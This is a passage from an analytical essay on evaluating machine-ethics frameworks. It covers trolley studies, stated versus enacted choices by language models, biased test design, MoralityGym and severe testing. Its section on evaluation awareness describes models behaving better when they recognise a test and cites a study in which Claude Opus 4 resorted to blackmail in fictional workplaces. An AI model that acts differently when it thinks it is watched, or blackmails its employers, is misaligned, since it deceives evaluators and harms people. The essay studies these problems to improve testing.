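Their explanations suggest what that was. Some said, as philosophers would expect, that it is better for one person to suffer than two, or that they refused to harm anyone actively. But one pointed out that the two people had each other, while the third was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Others wanted to take turns, or thought that fate had assigned the seats and they shouldn't interfere. A framework that counted only shocks would have left out these less expected reasons.

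### Small payoffs, years later

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' money. Dickinson recruited 301 people who had answered life-and-death trolley problems online four to five years earlier. They now saw 15 versions of a trolley problem in which each bag on the tracks held a $1 bonus, and chose whether to divert the trolley. In some randomly chosen groups, one person's choice decided which of the others lost their bonus.

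People who had minimised deaths throughout the old set were more likely to minimise lost bonuses throughout the new one than people who had at least once stood by while the trolley killed the larger number. Any link is surprising, given the years between the two sets and the change from lives to dollars.

The link may not be purely moral. Some versions contained no conflict, such as one with five bonuses on the main track and none on the other. Anyone who fails to pull the lever there has probably misread the question or isn't trying, and might well do the same in another online study. The best personal predictor of people's choices was their score on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they stop to check an answer that comes quickly to mind. Dickinson suggests that reflection may connect the two sets of choices, although high scorers made utilitarian choices less often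 in the old set and more often in the new one. The dark personality traits that had predicted immoral choices about imaginary deaths didn't predict immoral choices about real money.

### Are trolley problems the wrong cases to ask about?

Poor prediction could be a fault of hypothetical questions in general or of trolley problems in particular. In 2014, Bauman, McGraw, Bartels and Warren argued that sacrificial dilemmas are a bad way to study morality because people find them amusing rather than sobering, they are unrealistic, and they may trigger different mental processes from other moral situations. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* gives two ways the mental processes could differ. Habits of thought that suit everyday life may work badly in a strange setting, or the setting may not trigger them at all.

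One reply is that the structure of these dilemmas is quite common. Dickinson mentions a company that closes a small unit to save more jobs, and doctors who must decide which patients to treat first. Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, gives the example of a vaccine that will harm a few people and save many more. Guy Kahane, commenting on Conway's essay, thinks the moral dilemmas we care about go far beyond this kind of case. That seems right for the care robot, which will mostly deal with patients who don't want to take a pill.

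Some evidence also suggests that the strangeness matters less than the critics fear. According to *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, people still distinguished between cases like diverting the trolley and cases like pushing the man when researchers replaced the deaths with lost jobs, lost income or damaged property. These questions were still hypothetical, however, so the result only shows that answers carry over from one kind of imaginary case to another.

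Bialek (2019) rejects the suggestion that answers to trolley problems reveal "not much" about real moral decisions. Psychologists can use dilemmas to find out which features of a case affect people's judgement, even if the answers don't predict real choices.

*Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* proposes dilemmas from historical events, which participants found more realistic and engaging than trolley cases. These dilemmas may well produce more careful answers, but researchers would have to compare the answers with what people actually do to find out whether they also predict conduct better.

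### Which choices should a framework copy?

The readers' answers in the shock experiment predicted real conduct poorly, but they are a better standard of correctness for training the care robot, even though the robot will act in the real world. The people with real money behaved worse than the readers by almost any moral standard, and presumably by their own. A robot trained on their decisions would learn to let other people be hurt for about 60p a round.

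In the experiments with human volunteers, the real setting seems to have improved people's judgement, or at least informed it. Participants noticed who was sitting alone and who had already suffered. People answering a survey that mentions only numbers can't take such things into account.

Real conditions can therefore tempt people as well as inform them, and developers who collect real decisions need some way to tell which influenced a choice. They could ask participants afterwards whether they stand by what they did. A participant who switched to share out the pain would probably defend that choice openly, while one who kept £12 might be reluctant to discuss it.

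A developer still isn't justified in using a survey to predict how people will treat the machine. If patients say they would never deceive a care robot, that is weak evidence about how many pills they will throw away while pretending to have taken them.

### What language models say and what they choose

A language model's actions can also differ from its moral judgments. A study could compare the model's stated judgment of what is right, its prediction of what it would do, and what it does when it has the means to act. Most of the research covers only the first two, because a questionnaire is enough to measure them.

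*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares six models on cases where someone witnesses a crime and may know the criminal. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the criminals from strangers to close family. For each case, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model would. Each model answered the resulting 1,296 prompts three times.

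The models nearly always answered that reporting was right, with a median rate above 90% for every model. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the criminal was a friend or relative. Asked about a best friend who breaks into a house and takes the valuables, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it is right to report him and that people don't. The models' answers about what they would do were closer to their answers about what is right than to their predictions about people.

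The paper treats this as an inconsistency that could cause trouble in deployment, because the models' own decisions don't reflect what they predict about human loyalty. It's hard to see why they should. A model can predict that most people would protect a brother and still judge that they ought not to, and a model that does what it judges right looks more consistent than one that does what it expects of others. The criticism would be fair if loyalty to family sometimes made it right not to report a minor crime, but then the fault would be in the models' moral judgments.

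The larger problem is that the model only answered yes or no, with no real crime to report and nobody to report it to. The people in FeldmanHall and colleagues' study who had only a written scenario also gave answers that matched their principles, and 93% of them said they would give up all the money. We would expect a model's stated choice to match its principles on a questionnaire, whatever it would do if it could actually report a crime.

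In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) look for a gap between the reasons language models give and the choices they make. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including Heinz and the trolley, with three styles of prompt. Another language model then sorted the reasons into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for rules, to universal principles. The reasons belonged to the top two stages in 86% of responses, compared with about 20% among people.

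The models' reasons and choices mostly went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, argued from universal principles and then made choices that Kasat and colleagues consider typical of a lower stage. They call this moral decoupling and suspect that training has taught models to sound like advanced moral thinkers.

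The suspicion is plausible, but the measure is questionable. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, and people can defend the same choice with reasons from different stages. Heinz, for example, may steal the drug because he will miss his wife or because life matters more than property. Assigning a stage to the choice itself is therefore partly a guess. The result is better evidence that the models' reasons all sound alike than that their choices are inconsistent with those reasons.

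A better experiment would put the same case to the same model twice, first as a question and then as a task. The care robot's developers could ask their model whether it would call the doctor, then give it the patient's records and a working call function in a simulated home. They would have to compare the answers case by case, since the nurses example shows that totals can match even when many individual answers differ. They would also have to repeat each version, because a change in wording can change a model's verdict even when nothing is at stake.

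### When the system recognises the test

Even a simulated task can fail to predict real choices if the AI system recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The system may then adjust its behaviour to what the test seems to call for, and evaluators would mistake this for its ordinary behaviour.

The problem doesn't affect every framework. Neither the care robot's formula nor the consequence engine that steered a robot around a virtual hole had any way to represent being tested. Given the same inputs, either would make the same choice at home as in the laboratory. But a language model's training data includes a great deal about tests, including dilemmas that researchers give to language models. A competent patient, a single drug and a choice between two options may be enough for the model to recognise that the case is a test.

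Human participants do this too. The Ghent students suspected that the mice were safe, and FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who seriously doubted that their task was what it seemed. Psychologists deal with the problem by asking participants afterwards what they believed, assuming that most have little reason to lie. If researchers ask a model the same question, its answer is another output of the system they are testing.

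A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model respects a patient's wishes in 99% of the cases it recognises as tests and 80% of the cases it treats as real. If it recognises 70% of the test cases, it will score 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 80, or about 93%. In deployment, if it treats every case as real, it will respect the patient's wishes only 80% of the time. Its failure rate would then be 20%, compared with about 7% in the test.

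Running more cases wouldn't help. With 10,000 runs, the evaluators would know very precisely that the model scores 93% under test-like conditions. The earlier calculation, that 299 passes without a failure put the failure rate below 1%, assumes that the model treats a case the same way in a test as in use. A model that can tell a test from real use breaks that assumption, even if the evaluators drew their cases at random from real homes.

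A model may behave worse in a test than in ordinary use. It might take more risks because it believes that nobody can get hurt, just as people may have been more willing to push the man off the virtual footbridge because he wasn't real. The test would then make the model look worse than it is, as long as it is careful when it thinks the stakes are real. But it may also be careless with a real patient if it mistakes them for a test case.

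There is some evidence that what a model says about its situation correlates with how it behaves. In a 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic put language models in fictional workplaces where they could act against their employers. Its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test.

We would expect this if the model behaved better because it recognised a test, but the evidence is correlational. Nobody assigned the model its belief at random, so something else may have affected both the belief and the behaviour. Suppose, for example, that a model gets 100 detailed cases and 100 crude ones. It overrides the patient in half of the detailed cases and a tenth of the crude ones, and these rates don't depend on whether it believes a case is real. It also calls 80 of the detailed cases real, but only 20 of the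 crude ones.

| What the model calls the case | Detailed cases | Crude cases | Patient overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80 | 20 | 40 + 2 = 42 out of 100 |
| A test | 20 | 80 | 10 + 8 = 18 out of 100 |

The model overrides patients more than twice as often in cases it calls real, but this difference comes entirely from the detail in the cases, and the model's belief that a case is real has no effect. Repeating a single scenario rules out this explanation, but the model's reasoning still varies from run to run, and a line of thought that leads it to a harmful act may also lead it to treat the situation as real. The model might also settle on the harmless option first, then say the situation is a test as one more reason for it.

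A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so its silence doesn't show that it believes the case is real. If evaluators discard only the runs in which the model mentions a test, they may keep many in which it recognised one, and they will also change the mix of cases. To find out how the belief affects the model's choices, they would have to vary it while keeping the case the same. Telling the model that the patient is real is a crude way to do this, because people rarely say so about real patients, and saying it may make the model suspect a test.

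More realistic cases should make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, and if the money experiment is a guide, they may also bring stated choices closer to real ones. But developers have to get every added detail right. A model that has read a lot of real records may still recognize a test if the patient's records contain no typing errors, her daughter never rings, and she refuses her medicine at exactly six every evening.

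## How can the choice of dilemmas favour the framework being tested?

The care robot's developers usually write the test themselves, and they already know what they built the formula to do when they choose the cases. The test can then favour the framework without anyone being dishonest, because the same people's assumptions shape the framework, the cases and the answers.

### Cases in the framework's own terms

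The care robot's author thinks that refusing medicine creates a conflict between harm and autonomy, so her formula has those two variables. When she writes test cases, she naturally looks for situations where the two conflict. A painkiller and a heart drug come to mind because refusing them does different amounts of harm. She is less likely to think of a patient who cares mainly about who finds out about the illness.

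Even if the author thought of this patient, she would have to turn the story into two numbers before the robot could use it. Suppose that in one home, the robot's message goes to the doctor's private inbox. In another, it appears on a screen at the clinic's reception desk, where the patient's sister-in-law works, and the patient has said she doesn't want her family to know about her heart. Harm is 4 and autonomy is 3 in both homes, so the robot gets +5 and notifies the doctor both times. Many people would want it to find another way to reach the doctor in the second home. But both stories become the same row in the table, so adding more cases in this format wouldn't show anything more about privacy.

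Someone else could reveal the omission by reading the full stories and supplying the answers. The table might then contain two identical rows with different answers, which would suggest that a variable is missing. If the author fills in the answers by looking at the numbers, she will give both rows the same answer and not notice the omission.

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson worked on a real robot much like this one. According to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010), their robot followed a principle that a computer had discovered. The principle determined how often the robot reminded a patient to take her medicine and when it alerted a doctor or other supervisor that she wasn't taking it. Susan Anderson listed the duties the robot had to weigh: letting the patient benefit from the medicine, preventing harm and respecting autonomy. A developer who cared about privacy could still count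 a breach of it as a kind of harm, but only if she had thought of that possibility.

Their earlier program, MedEthEx, also depended on a person to code the cases. According to Zhong and colleagues, a biomedical ethicist gave the program the most ethical action for each training case and estimated how strongly every possible action satisfied or violated each duty. Much of the moral judgement is in those estimates, because rating a refusal as a 1 for harm instead of a 4 more or less decides the case before the program runs.

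Nallur raises a related problem with rule-based frameworks. The designer has to decide in advance which rules to implement, so the machine may be able to deal ethically only with the situations she anticipated. If she also writes the test, it will probably consist of situations she anticipated.

### Options that never appear

An author can also protect a framework by leaving out an option that it would wrongly choose. Suppose the patient refuses her heart drug on a night when the doctor can't come until morning, so that notifying the doctor would prevent only 2 units of harm. The robot could also crush the pill into her tea. This would prevent 4 units of harm but override her autonomy by 6. The formula gives these scores:

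| Action | Harm prevented | Autonomy overridden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | – | – | 0 |
| Notify the doctor | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Hide the pill in her tea | 4 | 6 | +2 |

If the drugged tea is among the listed actions, the robot would secretly drug a competent adult. If the author lists only the first two actions, the robot notifies the doctor and passes the test. She may have left out the tea because no decent nurse would consider it, but then her own judgement has ruled out the worst action, even though the result is attributed to the formula.

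### An answer key from the same theory

Suppose a second developer builds a care robot in which harm counts five times as much as autonomy. It calculates 5 × 1 − 3 = +2 for the refused painkiller, so it notifies the doctor, while the original robot accepts the refusal. Both robots notify the doctor about the heart drug. Both score 100% if each developer marks her own robot by her own view of how much harm matters, and 50% if each marks the other's robot instead.

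Zhong and colleagues found that this tie between a framework and its answer key is common. Developers who build an ethical machine from rules or a moral theory tend to check whether its behaviour is consistent with them, while developers who start from people's judgements tend to compare the machine's decisions with people's judgements. For example, one team built a system to mimic human decisions and compared its output with the answers of online workers.

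This pattern holds among the papers that Zhong and colleagues chose, with some exceptions. We would also expect it from sensible researchers, who want to know whether their system works as intended. But two frameworks can then both have excellent results and still recommend different actions. The results can't help a hospital choose between the two care robots, because neither developer has tested the number on which the robots differ.

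### Adjustments after the results

Developers usually run a framework more than once before publishing, and may adjust it between runs. Suppose the robot's developer first gives harm a weight of 1. The robot handles the painkiller and heart drug cases as she wants, so she adds a third, in which a patient has refused her blood-pressure tablets for two days. Harm is 2 and autonomy is 3, so the score is 2 − 3 = −1 and the robot accepts the refusal. The developer thinks it should notify the doctor. She raises the weight to 2, which changes the score to 4 − 3 = +1, and reports that the robot passed all three cases.

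The three passes establish little, because the author found a suitable weight on harm by looking at the answers. If *w* is that weight, the robot accepts the painkiller refusal when *w* − 3 is below zero, and notifies the doctor about the heart drug when 4*w* − 3 is above zero. It therefore passes both cases with any weight between 0.75 and 3. The blood-pressure case narrows this range to between 1.5 and 3. Once the author had found a weight in that range, the robot was bound to pass all three cases.

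The fit is still informative, since no weight would make the robot notify the doctor about the painkiller but not about the heart drug. The three cases therefore show that the author's verdicts are compatible with her kind of formula, but not that 2 is the right weight or that the formula will give acceptable verdicts in a fourth case.

Something similar probably happens in most projects, though few papers describe it. Nallur mentions that Vanderelst and Winfield had to code the scores for their Asimov robot carefully "to ensure that the robot chose correctly". Careful coding is part of building any robot, but if developers adjust the scores until a trial comes out right, that trial isn't independent evidence that the scores are good.

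The author could instead keep the weight and drop the case. If she writes 24 cases and publishes only the 12 that her robot gets right, the reported success rate is 100%. Mayo (2022) describes a medical scandal of this kind in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*. Researchers at Duke University had a model that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient, and over 100 people signed up for trials that relied on it. A student had warned that the researchers removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre applied the method with separate data for training and testing, its predictions were no better than chance.

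Testing a framework on new dilemmas is not enough if they are nearly the same as the training dilemmas. Suppose a care robot only copies the answer from the most similar case in its training. Its developers train it on ten refusals and test it on ten others, with different names and drugs but about the same levels of harm and autonomy. The robot will pass, and the developers may conclude that it has learned a principle. Anderson and Anderson report that they verified the principles from their later program, GenEth, with an ethical Turing test, which compares a program's choices with an ethicist's. The strength of the evidence from such a test depends on how much its dilemmas differ from the ones the program learned from.

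### Who sets the order in MoralityGym?

Many of these choices are unusually easy to see in *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark whose designers wrote them down. It turns variations on the trolley problem into 98 small grid worlds for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent has to reach a goal square while a trolley approaches, and it can pull levers or push people. Each agent receives one score for completing the task and another for morality.

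The morality score comes from a "morality chain", a list of norms in strict order of priority. The designers decide which norms to include, how to measure compliance with each one, and how to rank them. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. The weight of each higher norm is the sum of all the weights below it plus 1, with that total divided by a small number such as 0.01. With two norms and a divisor of 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1, so an improvement of one percentage point on the higher norm adds more to the score than perfect compliance with the lower one.

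In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, three die instead, and if it pushes a bystander in front of the trolley, only the bystander dies. Rosen and colleagues illustrate their scoring with two norms: don't personally harm anyone by pushing, and minimise deaths. Their formula gives each action these scores, depending on which norm comes first:

| Action | Deaths | Score if "don't push" comes first | Score if "minimise deaths" comes first |
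|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

An agent that stands still while five people die scores as almost perfectly moral when "don't push" is ranked first and almost completely immoral under the other ordering. The first ordering also scores it nearly as high as an agent that saves two lives by pulling the lever. Many people who would never push the bystander would still see a large moral difference between those two agents.

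Rosen and colleagues defend the chains they use in their experiments. For instance, they rank humans above animals and animals above robots because psychologists find that people judge harm to humans more seriously, and because human welfare is arguably more complex. Readers can dispute these arguments, but the quality of the arguments doesn't affect an agent's score.

The designers also used the chain to train one learner, PPO Shaped, which received the task reward minus a penalty for breaking the chain's norms. They then scored it with the same chain. It ranked first in all 14 combinations of chain and scenario in the main results, with scores from 0.786 to 0.996. This is good evidence that the learner can pick up an ordering from penalties, but not that the ordering is right.

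However, training on the benchmark's penalties doesn't guarantee success. PPO-Lagrangian trained on them too, using a different method, and scored only 0.024 in the standard lever scenario, where an agent acting at random scored 0.297. MoralityGym can therefore distinguish between ways of learning a given set of priorities. Some of its scenarios do this better than others. In one where the agent can sacrifice itself, random behaviour scored 0.955, perhaps because an agent that moves at random rarely pushes anyone.

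All seven norms that the designers scored in their experiments are about harm to humans, animals, robots or the agent itself. An appendix sketches chains for other subjects, including privacy and honesty, but Rosen and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't necessarily implement them. A care-home manager therefore couldn't use even a perfect score to judge whether an agent keeps secrets.

### What makes a test severe?

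A severe test is one that a defective framework would probably fail. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has developed it in detail. Mayo's minimal requirement for evidence is that somebody has done something to rule out the ways a claim could be false. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with the claim.

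A constructed calculation shows how much severity matters. Suppose a framework is equally likely to be sound or defective, and a sound one passes any given case 95% of the time. After a pass, the odds that the framework is sound are the original odds multiplied by this ratio:

probability that a sound framework passes ÷ probability that a defective one passes

On an easy case that a defective framework passes 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. A pass moves the odds from 1 to 1.06, a probability of 51%. Ten independent passes multiply the odds by (0.95 / 0.90)^10, or about 1.72, which raises the probability to 63%. On a severe case that a defective framework passes 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, and a single pass raises the probability to 83%.

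| Result | Easy case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 51% | 83% |
| Two independent passes | 53% | 96% |
| Ten independent passes | 63% | over 99.9% |
| One failure | 33% | 6% |

The framework would need 29 independent passes on easy cases to match one pass on the severe case. Ten variations on the same refusal may count as only one pass, which leaves the probability at 51%.

Selecting the cases can reduce the ratio to exactly 1. If the author publishes only the cases that her robot passed, the record will be perfect whether the robot is sound or defective, so it does not change the odds that the robot is sound. The same is true if she adjusts the weight until the three cases come out right, as long as some weight would also have made a defective formula pass them.

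Mayo distinguishes between a claim that is probable and one that is well tested, so the calculation isn't her own measure. Suppose an experienced team built the framework, and we are already 95% confident that it's sound. A pass on one easy case would raise our confidence to 95.3%. The claim would be very probable, but the case would have barely tested it, and we would be wrong to cite the case as the reason for our confidence. The odds calculation can represent this by separating the starting odds from the ratio. Mayo would go further and judge the test by its capacity to find errors, without giving the claim a probability.

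The calculation also treats "defective" as one condition, but a framework can be defective in many ways, and a case that is severe for one defect may be useless for detecting another. The case of the constructed patient who has thought for months about refusing her heart drug is severe for a robot that ignores autonomy, but a robot that ignores privacy will pass it as often as a sound one.

No test is likely to catch every possible defect. Newton's theory of gravity passed many precise tests that couldn't have exposed its errors, because Einstein's theory predicted nearly the same results. Developers can still say which defects their cases would probably have caught. The original painkiller and heart-drug cases would probably have caught a robot that always notifies the doctor or one that never does, but not much else.

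### Testing fidelity on purpose

Suppose a hospital's ethics committee has decided, after consulting patients, that preventing harm should count twice as much as respecting autonomy when someone refuses medicine. It hires a company to build a robot that follows this policy. The company's testers should describe their cases in terms of harm and autonomy and take the expected answers from the policy, because the hospital is paying for fidelity to the policy.

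Testing whether a machine follows a given framework is a legitimate aim, and it is the best defence of most tests in the field. A researcher need not believe that Kant was right to want to know whether a machine can follow his ethics. Such a test counts as verification. If a robot follows a committee's policy faithfully and ignores a patient's privacy as a result, the fault lies with the policy, and a test of the robot's fidelity would not reveal it.

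The defence works only if the policy exists separately from the program. If the formula in the code is the only statement of what the robot should do, the testers are comparing the program with itself. They also need cases that would reveal where the program departs from the policy, like the painkiller case that exposes the mistyped plus sign.

Formal proofs are usually much stronger than a few cases for this purpose, but Zhong and colleagues point out that a verified program can still have problems at a lower level of control. The care robot might correctly decide to notify the doctor and then fail to send the message.

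A developer overclaims if she tests only for fidelity and then concludes that the robot makes ethical decisions about refusals. Her cases can support the claim that the robot follows the committee's policy, but the broader conclusion also requires the policy to be a good one.

### Can a case be neutral between moral theories?

Nallur suggests that the usual set of dilemmas may reflect the biases of the technologists who use it. The care robot's table isn't neutral either, because its numbers treat harm and autonomy as amounts, where enough of one can make up for a loss of the other. Someone who thinks a competent adult has an absolute right to refuse medicine can't express this view by changing a 3 to a 9, because a large enough harm would still outweigh the higher score.

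Writing the case in ordinary prose helps, because readers with different theories can look for the features that matter to them. A utilitarian will want to know how likely the patient is to fall ill, and a Kantian whether the robot would have to deceive her. A virtue ethicist may ask what a kind and honest nurse would do. But the author still has to decide which facts to mention. In MoralityGym, an agent can observe where people are, how many there are and whether they have come to harm, but not whether anyone on the track agreed to be there. The agent therefore can't take consent into account, even if the theory being tested gives weight to it.

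An author could ask supporters of several theories what they would need to know about a case and include all of it. This seems like a realistic way to make the case fair to those theories. It wouldn't make the case neutral between all theories, since another theory could always depend on a fact nobody mentioned. Particularists would be the hardest critics to satisfy because they would object to any fixed list of relevant features. Zhong and colleagues explain that particularists treat moral theories as rules of thumb and want to judge every situation on its own terms.

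Another approach is to use separate cases for different theories. Zhong and colleagues describe the ETHICS dataset, whose everyday scenarios represent five perspectives: common-sense morality, duties, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Including several perspectives makes the collection as a whole less partisan, but a scenario written to illustrate utilitarianism will still emphasise what utilitarians care about. The dataset also includes only scenarios with a clear answer, which excludes many of those on which the theories disagree.

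A test can be useful without being perfectly neutral. If two care robots give different weight to harm, a case is fair to both when it includes the facts that either developer would consider relevant and neither developer chose the answer. This is much easier to arrange than neutrality between all moral theories.

### Is reflective equilibrium circular in the same way?

The author who raised the weight from 1 to 2 changed her principle to fit her judgement about a case. Moral philosophers do this all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines the method of that name as adjusting principles and judgements to each other, in the light of relevant arguments and theories, until they agree. It calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. If the method is respectable there, perhaps machine ethicists needn't worry about adjusting their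 frameworks and cases to each other.

Reflective equilibrium is partly circular, because the philosopher uses her judgements to support a principle and the principle to correct her judgements. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* cites the philosopher John Rawls's view that someone who finds a conception of justice appealing may well revise judgements that don't quite fit it. The care robot's author could do the same by deciding, after seeing the first result, that two days of missed tablets are the patient's own business.

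But a philosopher who uses the method is usually trying to work out what to believe, for which she has to start from something she already believes, and isn't claiming that her principle has passed a test. If she changes a principle to fit three judgements, it would be odd to say that it had predicted them. The robot's author makes this mistake when she uses the cases to set the weight and then reports them as successes. Adjusting the weight was a reasonable way to build the framework, but to test it she needs cases she didn't use to set the weight.

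The method also comes in a narrow and a wide form, and the narrow form is closer to what developers do. In a narrow equilibrium, a person's principles fit and organise her judgements about cases. The care robot's developer reaches one as soon as her formula gives the verdicts she wants, even if she has never considered privacy. In a wide equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. At least one of those would probably involve confidentiality, which doctors have long treated as a duty. She would then have to add a variable for privacy or explain why it doesn't matter here.

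Even a wide equilibrium can be mistaken, because someone with consistent prejudices may find principles that fit those prejudices and reject every argument against them. The method is safer when participants start with different judgements, since they are likely to notice different omissions. For example, a patient who has had to hide an illness from her family would probably think of the screen at the reception desk long before the robot's author did.

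## How should evaluators choose test dilemmas?

A hospital considering buying the care robot could ask that patient to help write the test. She would probably add a case about privacy, but someone still has to choose the other cases and decide who will mark them and which results would count against the robot. The timing of these decisions matters because the results can influence any decision that evaluators make after seeing them.

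### Stating the claim

Evaluators should begin by writing down what the test is meant to show and where the machine will work. "The robot handles refusals ethically" is too vague to test. A testable version might be "In private flats, the robot responds acceptably when an adult refuses a prescribed tablet." Evaluators then know whose refusals to collect, and readers can see that a good result wouldn't cover children or hospital wards.

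Dennis and colleagues complain that benchmarks rarely specify which ability they test. In their example, a chatbot that retrieves the information that creating revenge porn is wrong makes a moral judgement, while one that refuses to create it makes a moral decision. The choice of cases also depends on who will act, because the right action for a person may be wrong for a machine in the same circumstances. A robot that advises a nurse about refusals therefore needs different cases from one that calls the doctor itself.

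*Position* (2026) distinguishes whether a language model's answers reflect people's values from whether it can identify moral principles and apply them correctly. A care robot could give answers that reflect how much its patients value independence and still misapply the rule that a competent adult may refuse treatment, for instance by treating every forgetful patient as incompetent.

A developer may be tempted to narrow the claim until her robot is sure to satisfy it. The hospital should therefore write the claim itself, since it knows what it wants the robot for.

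### Finding cases in records

Evaluators should then look for cases in the records of the place where the robot will work. Incident reports show what has gone wrong, ethics consultations show what staff found difficult, complaints show what patients minded, and logs show what happens on an ordinary evening. Invented refusals of medication tend to be clear, whereas a real log may mention that a nurse found a tablet next to the kettle, without establishing whether the patient refused it.

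Evaluators should use a random sample of log entries to estimate how often the robot would go wrong. Fifty cases from the complaints file are more likely to expose a defect, but they can't support that estimate because they come only from evenings that went badly enough for someone to complain.

Records also have gaps. A patient who hides her pills in a plant pot appears in the log as someone who takes them, and patients who rarely complain may be the least able to. If no robot has worked in these flats before, the records will only show patients refusing nurses, and people may find it easier to refuse a machine. Anonymizing the records can also remove what made a case difficult, such as the receptionist being the patient's sister-in-law.

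### Writing, coding and marking

People outside the project should turn the records into test cases, because otherwise the developers' assumptions will shape the test as well as the framework. They should first write each case as a story. Two other people should then separately convert it into the numerical ratings the robot needs. If their ratings lead the robot to opposite choices, its inputs are unreliable, and the hospital should know that before anyone argues about the weights.

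Dennis and colleagues advise people who contribute cases to consider what information the machine would realistically have when it starts to decide. They also mention a published set of dilemmas for eldercare robots, by Ramanayake and Nallur, which could save the hospital some writing. Someone would still have to convert these into a form a computer can use, and the hospital would need to find ordinary cases elsewhere because the set contains only dilemmas.

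Recruiting outside authors online is cheap, but evaluators may end up testing a language model on cases that another model wrote. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses to online surveys may be inauthentic, and one study in which up to 45% of submissions involved language models. The first range is too wide to be very useful, but evaluators who want human-written cases should probably recruit people they can meet.

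Before anyone runs the robot, a panel should record which responses it would accept in each case and how many failures it would allow. People can easily justify what the robot did once they have seen it. For example, if the robot accepts a third refusal in a row, one person may call that respect and another may call it neglect.

If the panel later finds that it made a mistake, or the robot does something sensible that nobody listed, such as ringing the pharmacist, the panel can change its answer as long as it also publishes the original. People who don't know which system made the choice should decide whether the change is justified.

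### Sealing the cases and reporting the runs

Developers need some cases to practise on, but evaluators should keep the final set sealed so that nobody can adjust the robot to fit it. A sealed set loses its value if developers can keep trying. Suppose a defective robot has a 20% chance of passing. If developers submit ten defective versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Evaluators should therefore allow only one attempt or write new cases for each attempt.

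Evaluators should then report every case they ran, including crashes and abandoned runs. For a language model, they also need to record exactly what they tested. Dennis and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, because the company has altered its weights, safety policies or hidden instructions. They recommend publishing the date, version and settings, and saving the outputs. Full reporting lets readers see when cases were poorly selected, but it doesn't improve the selection.

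### Which kinds of case does a test need?

Some test cases should have answers that nearly everyone accepts. For example, if a patient refusing her heart drug has chest pain, the robot should get help. A robot that fails such a case lacks basic competence, whichever moral theory the hospital prefers.

To choose between two competent robots with different priorities, the hospital needs cases on which their frameworks disagree, because agreed cases can't help it choose. If the formulas are simple, it can calculate where those disagreements are. The original care robot calls the doctor when 2 × harm is greater than autonomy, and its rival does so when 5 × harm is greater, so they disagree when harm is between a fifth and a half of autonomy. If autonomy is 3, that range is 0.6 to 1.5, which includes the painkiller case. If autonomy is 9, it is 1.8 to 4.5, which includes the patient who has thought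 for months about refusing her heart drug. The evaluators may not be able to mark either robot wrong in these cases, but the hospital can see which robot's choices it prefers.

Evaluators should give language models each contested case several times, because a hospital can't choose a robot for its priorities if they change from one evening to the next. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues warn that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint.

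The test also needs pairs of cases that differ in a single feature. The feature should matter in some pairs (for example, whether the robot's message appears in a private inbox or on the screen at reception) and not in others (for example, whether the refusal happens on a Tuesday). Evaluators need both kinds, since a robot that never varies its response would pass every pair in which the feature is irrelevant. In their work on moral sensitivity, Kilov and colleagues add that an irrelevant change should be one that could plausibly distract the model, since ignoring a change too weak to distract it proves little. Two experts checked 30 of their altered cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

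Sometimes the right response is to ask a question, wait or hand the decision to a person. In their earlier study, Kilov and colleagues listed the failure to test for this as one of three significant shortcomings in existing tests. Evaluators can withhold a fact that the robot could learn by asking, such as whether the patient has already taken a tablet today. But a robot that passed every decision to a nurse would do very well on such cases, so the test also needs emergencies in which stopping to ask is a mistake.

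To find cases the framework has no variables for, an outsider can read the developer's list of variables and look for what is missing. According to Dennis and colleagues, machines differ widely in the qualities they take into account. GenEth's ethical principles even include a robot's readiness for work, which affects how often it recharges. A robot doesn't have to resolve a problem it has no variable for, but it should hand the problem over instead of calculating as usual.

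Finally, the test needs many cases in which nothing is wrong, such as a patient who is only delaying to finish her tea, so that evaluators can detect false alarms.

### Generating cases automatically

Even several hundred written cases will include only a small fraction of the circumstances a machine might meet. Software engineers often use a program to generate their tests. *Ethics Testing* (2026) identifies two obstacles to doing this for the ethics of generative AI: there are no systematic criteria for how much the tests should cover, and no standard of correctness for judging the system's output.

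In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose starting with a test model, a formal description of what the machine can perceive and do, and how good or bad its actions are. Their example is a self-driving car that meets an ambulance. Damaging another car scores −0.5, failing to give way to the ambulance scores −1 and hitting a person scores −2. The car's action counts as correct if it scores nearly as well as the best one available.

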